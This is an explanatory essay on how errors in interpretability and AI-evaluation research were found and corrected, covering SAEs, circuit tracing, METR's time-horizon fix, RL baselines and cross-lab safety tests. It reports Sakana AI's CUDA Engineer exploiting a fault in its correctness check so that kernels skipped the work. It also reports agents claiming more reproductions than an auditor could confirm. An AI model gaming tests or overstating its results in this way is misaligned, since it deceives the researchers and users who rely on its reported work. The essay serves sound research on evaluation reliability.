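Both programs got the main number right, but the SAEs worked over a narrower range than a reader of the table would have assumed. Marks warned that anyone who used them on ordinary text would quickly have problems. He also found a mistake in Bloom's calculation of the variance explained, but correcting it barely changed the results. Three people and two independent evaluation programs were needed to settle the matter, and a reviewer with only the written post would have had little chance of settling it.

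People were already building on the SAEs during this time. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, put them online, and by February 2025, 19 other posts had linked to Bloom's. The links give a rough idea of how far the release had spread, though a post could link to it without using the SAEs. *A note on ghost grads* describes another bug in that method, which its author had seen in a couple of independent implementations. They added a constant to the dead features' output before comparing it with the error.

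### An explanation from a second laboratory

In Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, from April 2024, Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked out a probable reason why ghost grads had done worse than resampling in the team's tests. He calculated how the extra loss changes a dead feature's weights and found that the size of the change is roughly proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of dead features. The last dead feature in a large SAE therefore gets a very large change, although it is no harder to revive than when many features were dead.

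He fixed this by multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of features that are dead. In an SAE with M features, N of them dead, the push on each dead feature becomes about (1/N) × (N/M), or 1/M, regardless of N. This change made ghost grads competitive with resampling on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

It may also explain why Anthropic's bug helped. Marking every feature as dead sets N equal to M, which shrinks the push to about the same 1/M. Rajamanoharan found that the original method improved as he treated all features as dead for longer, up to 100,000 steps, but his corrected version did not. He presents the explanation as a conjecture, but both results fit it well.

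Anthropic had already lost interest in the method by the time Google DeepMind published this analysis, so the analysis did little to correct a mistaken belief. It did provide a reason, which Anthropic had said it lacked, and advice for people still using ghost grads. It also reported that the exponential rule could make training break down if a feature the program had counted as dead suddenly fired strongly, and that capping the exponential fixed this.

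The correction reached the literature fairly quickly. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (May 2024) reported recent findings that ghost grads were suboptimal. But the method remained in use. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) used a variant by default and reported fewer dead features and better scores with it than without it. *Aligned Training* (2026) still listed ghost grads among the standard remedies two years after Anthropic lost interest.

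These later users may have been right, since Google DeepMind had also found that ghost grads beat doing nothing, which was the comparison made in 2025. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that ghost grads partially helped on some models, mainly when features died during training rather than because of how the data were arranged at the start. Both the January claim and the summary "ghost grads don't work" are therefore too broad.

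The underlying idea has lasted better than the method. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) trains its SAEs with a different extra loss that makes dead features describe the remaining error, and no SAE had more than 3 dead features out of 16,384 at its recorded checkpoints. Anthropic moved to a small penalty on features that don't fire, which it described in a January 2025 update and had found extremely helpful. That update also includes a correction, because an earlier version left out a square root in the formula for the starting weights.

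Ghost grads are a poor guide to how often Anthropic's training advice fails, because people remember them only because Anthropic changed its mind. The January 2025 recipe also used an activation rule called JumpReLU, and *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* reports that the method did well in outside tests. On artificial data, it settled on the correct number of active features across a range of settings.

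### Google DeepMind's negative results of 2025

Work on dead features made SAEs better at reconstructing a model's activity, but it didn't establish whether the features were useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing this on a practical task. The task was to recognise when a user wants a language model to do something harmful, including when the request uses a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past the model's safety training.

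The researchers compared two kinds of detector on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's internal activity. An SAE probe uses only one or a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They used 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 similar ones for validation, and 3,850 from a different distribution, with new sources and new jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts were designed to look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

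Smith and colleagues had expected SAE probes to do better than a linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, since a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and validation and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes with one SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

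The SAEs had been trained on general text, so Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on conversations, which closed about half the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activity. These probes scored almost as well on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 lower with the fine-tuned SAEs. The reconstruction lacked some of the information the detector needed.

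SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. A feature for question marks separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones suspiciously well, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other formatting differences before the main comparison, and the cleanup probably helped the linear probe too. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read the data.

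The researchers decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority and keep SAEs as one tool among several. They also suggested that the field had invested too much in SAEs. Results from one task would not have been enough to persuade them, but other groups had found similar results. Most notably, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets and found no consistent advantage over ordinary methods, even with little data or many wrong labels.

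Kantamneni and Engels had been more optimistic a few months earlier. They had posted early results from 60 datasets in which probes using SAE features seemed competitive. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), they describe how the promising results disappeared:

- **Noisy labels.** SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. Kantamneni and Engels had picked the best method by its test score, much as Ines picked her saved copy. When they picked by validation score, they could no longer reliably tell which method would win.
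- **Faults in datasets.** They thought only SAE probes could find certain accidental patterns. Nanda, who supervised the project, suggested checking whether an ordinary probe could do the same, and it could.
- **Whole passages.** SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets when they used only the last token and 19.6% when they combined information from every token. Against a stronger baseline that also used every token, they won on 8.7%.

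This is good evidence that discussing half-finished results can catch an overclaim. Nanda's suggestion came before the paper and was a question someone could ask after seeing one slide. A code review might have missed all three problems, because the programs did what the authors intended but the comparisons were too easy for the SAEs.

### Earlier signs and later replies

Researchers had expressed doubts about SAEs in informal updates for more than a year. In January 2024, Anthropic described training SAEs on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The features looked meaningful, but the team found no clear sign that they were the network's "true features", and it noted the same pattern in its newer work on language models. In February, a reader of Bloom's post pointed out that replacing GPT-2's activity with an SAE's reconstruction could raise the model's prediction error by 0.3,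 roughly the difference between a model with 2.8 billion parameters and one with 410 million. The comparison was rough because conditions differed between the models, but Bloom replied that the poor recovery bothered him quite a bit.

The April 2024 update from Google DeepMind came closest to a test of usefulness. The team tried to steer a model's writing by adding a direction to its internal activity. A single SAE feature for anger worked better than the existing method, but the wedding features that the researchers picked because they made sense did much worse. The team called this one of the first successes of SAEs in controlling language models and planned to continue.

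Readers could therefore have known by April 2024 that SAE features were incomplete and only sometimes useful. The updates did not compare SAEs with linear probes, which need little compute, on a practical task. Google DeepMind reported 11 months later, about 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, that a linear probe did better in such a comparison. By then, researchers had built large public collections of SAEs, including Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, and several benchmarks for comparing them. A small test on one practical task in early 2024 might have redirected some of that work, although the SAEs available then were worse, so a negative result would have been easier to dismiss.

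Several people objected that the tests were unfair to SAEs. One reader of the post by Smith and colleagues argued that a linear probe is designed to find a concept that humans have already defined and labelled, while an SAE is supposed to find the concepts the model uses, which might include a slightly different concept of harmful intent. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. A reader of Kantamneni and Engels's post said that even a perfect SAE could lose their comparison, partly because they used the same layer of the model for every task.

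These objections seem right, and Smith and colleagues had already written that they were no longer sure a perfect SAE should win. But the objections don't include an example of a task where SAEs clearly do better. Marks came closer to giving one. He accepted that SAEs might be little more than a sophisticated way of grouping data, and said he had treated them that way for some time. But he argued that they could still remove an unwanted influence, such as gender in a classifier of occupations, when nobody has labelled data to isolate it. He conceded that simply deleting gendered words had also worked well in his test, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems.

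SAE research has continued. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) uses SAEs to look for physical features inside a weather forecasting model, where researchers may not know in advance which concepts to label. Much of the 2026 work described earlier tests or improves SAEs, which is roughly what Smith and colleagues recommended. The negative results were a good reason to expect less from SAEs, particularly as detectors, but not to stop using them to explore unfamiliar models.

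### Circuit tracing in several laboratories

Anthropic's next major method used the transcoder, which is related to the SAE. A transcoder predicts the output of one part of a model from its input, using a small number of active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can contribute to all the later layers. Researchers use the features to draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influence each other and the answer for a single prompt. "Error nodes" in the graph represent whatever the transcoder doesn't explain. In March 2025, Anthropic published ten investigations in which it used this method to study its model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

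By August 2025, members of Anthropic's fellowship programme had written a public library for the method, EleutherAI had independently released another, and Goodfire had written its own version. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, reported that the new graphs reproduced many of the original findings. For example, when Google's Gemma 2 2B completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before features for saying "Austin". The graphs also showed shortcuts that went straight from Dallas to Austin.

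*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes interventions on the same example. Suppressing the Texas features changed the answer to Albany, the capital of New York, and adding a California feature changed it to Sacramento. This is better evidence than the graph alone because it shows that the features affect the answer. But the groups worked on small open models, so they replicated the method and some kinds of mechanism rather than the original results on Claude.

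Goodfire tested circuit tracing on a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. Earlier work had shown how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Certain neurons suppress years before the first date and promote years after it. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports that a cross-layer transcoder also revealed features that promote larger numbers, without the earlier study's laborious experiments.

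The match was only partial. One of the most influential features promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the first date, so it could favour 62 even after 1790. Another affected the answer only when the first date ended in 11. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which has no obvious use in this task. Goodfire had chosen the features using a single prompt and thinks that combining several might give a cleaner picture. Without the earlier study for comparison, the graph might have looked like a complete explanation.

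Lindsey and colleagues found a related problem with addition. Their attribution graphs showed many separate features for particular combinations of numbers, much like entries in a lookup table, whereas other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. A transcoder can reproduce the right outputs while breaking up the structure that produced them. In many other cases, the error nodes were so prominent that the researchers couldn't follow the important steps.

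The groups also compared ways of building transcoders. Cross-layer transcoders generally did better than simpler ones, as Anthropic had reported, even with the same number of parameters. Adding a direct connection around the transcoder reduced its reconstruction error but didn't improve the graphs for GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues also warned that the penalty Anthropic now used against dead features can create an illusion of improvement by keeping useless features alive. Ghost grads carried the same risk, since a count of live features doesn't measure whether they are useful.

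Researchers, including some at Anthropic, identified these problems within about five months. Anthropic had already described many limitations in the original work, so the collaboration mostly added examples and detail. By August, people had generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia. Many of the people using these graphs would have needed to know that a graph explains how the model handles one prompt and may hide a more general method.

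According to Lin, who works on Neuronpedia and took part in the collaboration, Anthropic spent significant time helping other organisations implement the method properly. Four teams then split the work of testing eleven kinds of transcoder, which would have been slow for any one team. They also released trained transcoders and code.

This help makes replication faster but less independent. If Anthropic explains how to handle an ambiguous step, every group will handle it the same way, and nobody will learn whether the choice matters. A shared library can also spread one bug to all its users. EleutherAI's separate library and Goodfire's own code offer some protection. The groups could get more protection by running all three programs on the same prompt and transcoder and comparing the graphs.

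## Cases from AI evaluation

An evaluation usually produces one number, and many people quote it without reading how it was calculated. If the calculation contains an error, the number may still look reasonable. For several such errors in 2025 and 2026, public records give enough dates to estimate how long they lasted.

### METR's time-horizon correction

On 20 February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 14.5 hours, meaning METR expected it to succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person that long. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gives both figures in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

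*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new measurements in November that replace both figures, after METR had added tasks that take people much longer. The old figures are still useful here because METR explained the mistake in detail.

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They had skilled people do most of the tasks to find out how long each one takes, and then had each AI agent try every task several times. For each agent, they fitted a curve for the probability p of success at a task that takes a person time t:

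p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

When t equals h, p is one-half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon equals h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Analysts usually choose the values of h and β that make the agent's actual passes and failures most likely. Until March 2026, METR's program instead maximised C times the log-likelihood minus β², with C set to 10. The β² term penalises steep slopes. This is a form of regularisation, which statisticians often use to keep a model from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset. But the penalty pulled β towards zero, and with a slope of zero an agent would be as likely to finish a ten-hour task as a one-minute task.

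Suppose a strong model passes two-thirds of four-hour tasks, and the curve has to go through that point. With a slope of 0.6, the curve falls to 50% at 12.7 hours. If a penalty flattens the slope to 0.5, the curve falls to 50% at 16 hours, so removing the penalty would cut the 50% horizon by about a fifth. The flatter curve falls below 80% sooner, though, so the penalty shortens the 80% horizon from 76 minutes to 60.

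Weak models fail most of the tasks, so the data anchor their curves at a success rate below 50%. Flattening those curves then makes the 50% horizon too short. Alexander Barry described this pattern in a note for METR on 20 March. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, affected those of earlier models less, and generally raised 80% horizons.

### A check that had gone out of date

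The penalty had probably been part of the method since March 2025. The formula that Kwa and colleagues published doesn't include it, but their sensitivity analysis varied "a logistic regression regularization parameter between 0.01 and 0.2". Setting C to 10 is equivalent to a parameter of 0.1, within that range. If this is the same penalty, it stayed in the method for about a year, and the team had tested its effect and found it harmless.

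The test may have been adequate at the time. Kwa and colleagues were checking whether their choices affected the forecast date for a one-month horizon, which depends mostly on how fast horizons grow from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the original study, had a horizon of about an hour, and many of the tasks were shorter than that and some were much longer. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Few tasks were hard enough to show where its success rate fell below one-half, so the penalty had more influence on its estimated horizon. METR would have needed to repeat its 2025 check as models approached the limit of its tasks.

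It isn't clear who noticed the mistake or how. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records the correction in one line of its dated list of updates, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists it among the organisation's outputs. Neither these sources nor Barry's note names the person who found the mistake. The 14.5-hour estimate stood for only 11 days, so other people had little time to build on it.

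METR checks its evaluations carefully in other ways. It makes about 1,000 runs for each model, uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and has several people review the suspicious runs. The process takes at least one to two weeks. But even a perfect review of the runs can't reveal a fault in the formula METR later applies to all of them.

A weekly meeting would probably have missed the fault too, because a curve with a slope of 0.5 looks much like one with a slope of 0.6. A colleague writing new code from the published formula would have had a better chance of catching it, because the new code would have left out the penalty and produced steeper slopes than METR's.

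Barry had done something close to this before the correction. He built a different version of the time-horizon model and compared it with METR's soon after the results for Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025. His 80% horizons for the best recent models were about twice as long as METR's. He thought part of the difference came from how he had selected his data. The penalty, which made METR's 80% horizons too short, may explain another part. This comparison could have led someone to find the mistake, but METR doesn't say whether it did.

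### Larger uncertainties than the mistake

Barry wrote his note partly because one clear mistake makes people wonder whether there are others. He tried a range of reasonable alternatives to METR's choices, and several changed recent models' 50% horizons by more than the correction had.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Remove the penalty | Up to 20% shorter |
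| Use other plausible curves | Up to 35% shorter |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, usually within 5 to 10% for other models |
| Count no task as longer than eight hours | 10 to 15% shorter |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% shorter, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Draw a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction |

METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and covered only the uncertainty in the last row. The central estimates before and after the correction, 14.5 and 12 hours, are both well inside it. Readers who took the interval into account therefore had little reason to change their minds after the correction, but those who quoted only the central estimate had more reason to.

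In one check, Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though it now passed more tasks. The curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing very short tasks, so a few such failures make the curve much flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A broken two-minute task that every model fails could therefore make a strong model look better at ten-hour tasks. A group could find such tasks by listing those that its best model fails but a person finishes in a few minutes.

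The check on public tasks tested for a leak like Ines's. The suite has about 230 tasks, and the solutions to 34 of them are public. Without those 34 tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems that METR had published in full. On one of these problems, the success rate rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6.

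METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained Opus 4.6 on the public tasks. Anthropic said it had not, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks of the same type, so Barry suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result. That explanation seems reasonable, and asking Anthropic took little work.

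Barry also tested how well each curve predicted results on tasks that weren't used to fit it. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions. So some restraint on the slopes was sensible, but METR's penalty pulled them towards zero when it should have pulled them towards their average. A reviewer who noticed the penalty and remembered only that regularization is good practice could easily have approved it.

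### Contributions from outside METR

METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data, so outsiders can rerun the calculation or try a different one. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) fitted other curves to the data and released code that repeats the whole analysis with one command.

*How to game the METR plot*, another critique, objects to drawing large conclusions from estimates based on only 14 tasks. It also points out that in the 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours, and the curve could fit those failures only by underestimating its success on the shorter tasks. This was a real weakness in the curve, but a different one from the penalty.

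A contributor to HCAST, the largest part of METR's task suite, examined the tasks for which METR had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that using estimates had surprisingly little effect on the results. One possible reason was that most of these tasks were so hard that no AI passed them, so a wrong time hardly changed the curve. That reason would no longer have held by 2026, when METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 19 tasks longer than eight hours and Opus 4.6 was passing most of them.

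The most useful exchange followed a post that overclaimed, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. The post reanalyses METR's data with a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It concludes that several growth curves fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts. It also states that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR calculated success on a typical task of each length and ignored the especially hard ones.

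A METR researcher replied that METR's curve uses the results of every task, including the hard ones, so it comes closer to describing a task picked at random. The author conceded that the original criticism was wrong on this point. The researcher also mentioned older data that the author had left out. The author added an analysis that included them, but it didn't change the conclusion about growth curves much.

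Barry suggested that the remaining disagreement arose because the author had treated estimated and measured human times alike, which made tasks of the same length look more varied in difficulty than they were. METR's data file distinguishes the two in a column that Barry admitted was "not especially clearly named". When Kovacs and colleagues asked psychologists about their teams' most frequent mistakes, unclear names or definitions of data came up most often. In the same discussion of METR's data, another reader noticed that Barry had misstated the direction in which his 80% horizons differed from METR's, contradicting his own plot.

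Open data and a comment section therefore helped people catch several errors, most of them in the outsiders' own work. METR doesn't credit any outsider with finding the penalty. If it had been in the code since 2025, public access alone did not lead to a quick correction. Most of these critics wanted to improve on METR's method or question what it measures, and neither requires checking whether the code does what the paper describes.

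In January 2026, about six weeks before the correction, one of the original paper's main authors wrote an informal note for METR on the limits of time horizons. He said he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He called the 80% horizon something of an afterthought, explained why the curve fits high and low success rates poorly, and passed on a colleague's concern about the lack of measured times for long tasks. The note doesn't mention the penalty, but a reader who followed its advice would have ignored a 20% difference between two models, so the mistake would have done them little harm.

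### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

METR's mistake changed a number by up to a fifth, but a faulty test can also show an effect that doesn't exist. On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write kernels, the small programs that run calculations on a graphics processor. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company reported kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use.

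The system wrote many versions of a kernel, tested them for correctness and speed, and developed the best ones further. But the program that checked correctness had a fault in how it handled memory, and the system found a way to exploit it. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), some kernels avoided the correctness check altogether. Such kernels can easily be very fast, because they don't have to produce the right answer and can skip most of the work.

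Outside users discovered this when they ran the published kernels and couldn't reproduce the speed-ups. In a statement reposted in *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), Sakana credited one of them, the user @main_horse, and apologised to its readers. It said the system had also found other ways to exploit the benchmark's tasks. Sakana had already made the test harder to cheat and was revising the paper and its results.

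All of this happened by 24 February, four days after the announcement. Conference review would have taken months, and the reviewers might never have run a kernel. The outsiders were quick because Sakana had released the kernels and anyone with a suitable processor could time one. As with Bloom's SAEs, public release worked well when it gave readers something they could run.

If the results had been shared earlier, the right person would probably have caught the problem. An engineer who knows how fast a processor can move data can estimate the shortest possible time for a calculation, and a kernel that beats this limit must be skipping part of the work. This check takes a few minutes and needs only the number on the slide. A colleague could also have written a second test from scratch and run the ten fastest kernels through it.

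The search made an undetected fault more likely. A person who writes one kernel may never come across a flaw in the test, but a system that tries thousands of versions and keeps the fastest will select any version that exploits the flaw, because no legitimate version can match its speed. The best results of an automated search therefore deserve the most suspicion.

### Baselines in reinforcement-learning papers

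A result can also look too good because the comparison is too weak. In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, a post about seven popular papers that used reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. Some of the papers reported gains from random rewards or from training on a single example. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores the papers reported for the models before reinforcement learning with scores from the models' developer and from other standardised tests.

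In most of the seven papers, the starting scores were far too low because of unsuitable prompts or settings, or because the grading programs failed to recognise some correct answers. When Chandak, Goel and Prabhu used properly measured starting scores, much of the gain disappeared, and some models were worse after training than before.

Ines could have made this mistake as well. Suppose her scoring program accepts only answers that the model puts in a box, and 40 of the base model's 500 answers are correct but unboxed. The base model's score should be 66%, not 58%. The trained model loses no points this way, because training rewards boxed answers and so teaches it to use the box. Eight points of her 13-point gain would come from formatting, even if there were no leak and she had chosen her saved copy fairly.

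This gives a third possible explanation for the surprising Qwen results, besides the leaked benchmark and the view of Wu, Wang and colleagues that such training works wherever a model is already good at a task. The explanations can all be partly true, since a model may recite some problems from memory and lose points for formatting on others. The weak baselines show that these papers measured the effect of reinforcement learning badly, not that it has no effect.

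Several of the seven papers had appeared the same month, so the criticism reached readers long before conference reviewers could have reported, though after the papers had attracted a lot of attention. Each group could have found the problem in its first week by comparing its starting score with the one the model's developer had published. A weekly meeting is a good place to make this comparison because it requires no access to the code and somebody in the room may well have run the same model. A colleague who sees 58% on a slide and remembers a higher figure from the developer's report can point out the difference.

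Researchers have less reason to make this comparison themselves, because a low score before training makes their method look better. A group could protect itself by having someone other than the method's inventor measure the baseline and try to get the highest score possible without training.

### Rival laboratories and government institutes

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety evaluations on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so that the tests could run. They published their findings on 27 August.

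In this exercise, the labs mainly checked each other's models rather than each other's results, but they also tested the evaluations themselves. Evaluations that a company develops on its own models can depend on how those models behave. Anthropic warned that exact comparisons would be unfair because it knew its own models much better and had different access to OpenAI's. OpenAI found that automatic grading of attempts to get past a model's safety training was sometimes unreliable, and that someone had to read the answers to interpret the scores.

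In one test, OpenAI asked models factual questions without letting them look up the answers. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less and made more mistakes. Claude would rank higher if the score counted only wrong answers, and OpenAI's models would if it counted only right ones. Neither scoring method is a bug, but a team that tests only its own models can go a long time without noticing how much its ranking depends on which one it uses.

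The companies ran the tests in June and July, so the findings took roughly two months to reach the public. The models were already on sale, and sharing earlier would have meant exchanging unreleased models, which rivals have obvious reasons to avoid. Tests would be easier to exchange. If OpenAI sent Anthropic a new grading program in its first week, Anthropic could run it on a few hundred Claude answers and return the ones the program graded incorrectly, without either company revealing anything about its next model.

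Government AI safety institutes from several countries have run three joint tests through an international network since late 2024. The third, in 2025, examined AI agents, including whether they leak sensitive information, assist with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Its main purpose was to improve testing methods, so the institutes were looking for faults in their tests while they could still change them.

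The participants found that pass rates alone were hard to interpret. Settings such as the number of steps an agent may take can affect its score, and the full records of its actions contain problems that the score doesn't reflect. AI judges also disagreed with people about some of the results, which is a particular concern in languages that few members of a testing team can read. An institute working alone in English would have had little chance of noticing these disagreements, but the participants could because each brought speakers of its own language.

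These exercises are encouraging, but they don't show that joint testing finds faults sooner than careful work by one team. Neither had a comparison group, and nobody recorded when each faulty test was first used.

### AI agents as authors

People wrote the claims about the programs that Sakana's system produced. Agents now write both programs and claims, and the agents in RECLAIM claimed far more reproductions than an auditor could confirm.

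The auditor could compare each claim with a published number. A group that asks an agent for something new has no published number to check against and may have only the agent's account.

One precaution would be to test the agent first on a question that the group has already answered but not published. The people who did the original work could compare the agent's write-up with their own results and see what was missing. The test would become less reliable after publication, because newer models might have learned the answer in training.

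AI models also seem to have trouble designing tests. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to propose new evaluations and had its own researchers score them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. This fits METR's wider results, in which models do best on tasks whose answers a program can check.

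METR's researchers scored the proposals because that was part of the study, so the result is little evidence of how long an agent's exaggerated claim would go unnoticed in an ordinary project. A researcher who asks agents to run ten experiments overnight may read ten confident summaries in the morning and open the logs for only one.

Earlier sharing could help if the agent shared raw results instead of a finished argument. An agent can go from an idea to a polished paper without anyone seeing a plot. Ines's group could have the agent stop after the first result and post the score of every run, the baseline and the command that produced them, with no conclusion. A colleague could then write down what the numbers support before reading the agent's interpretation.
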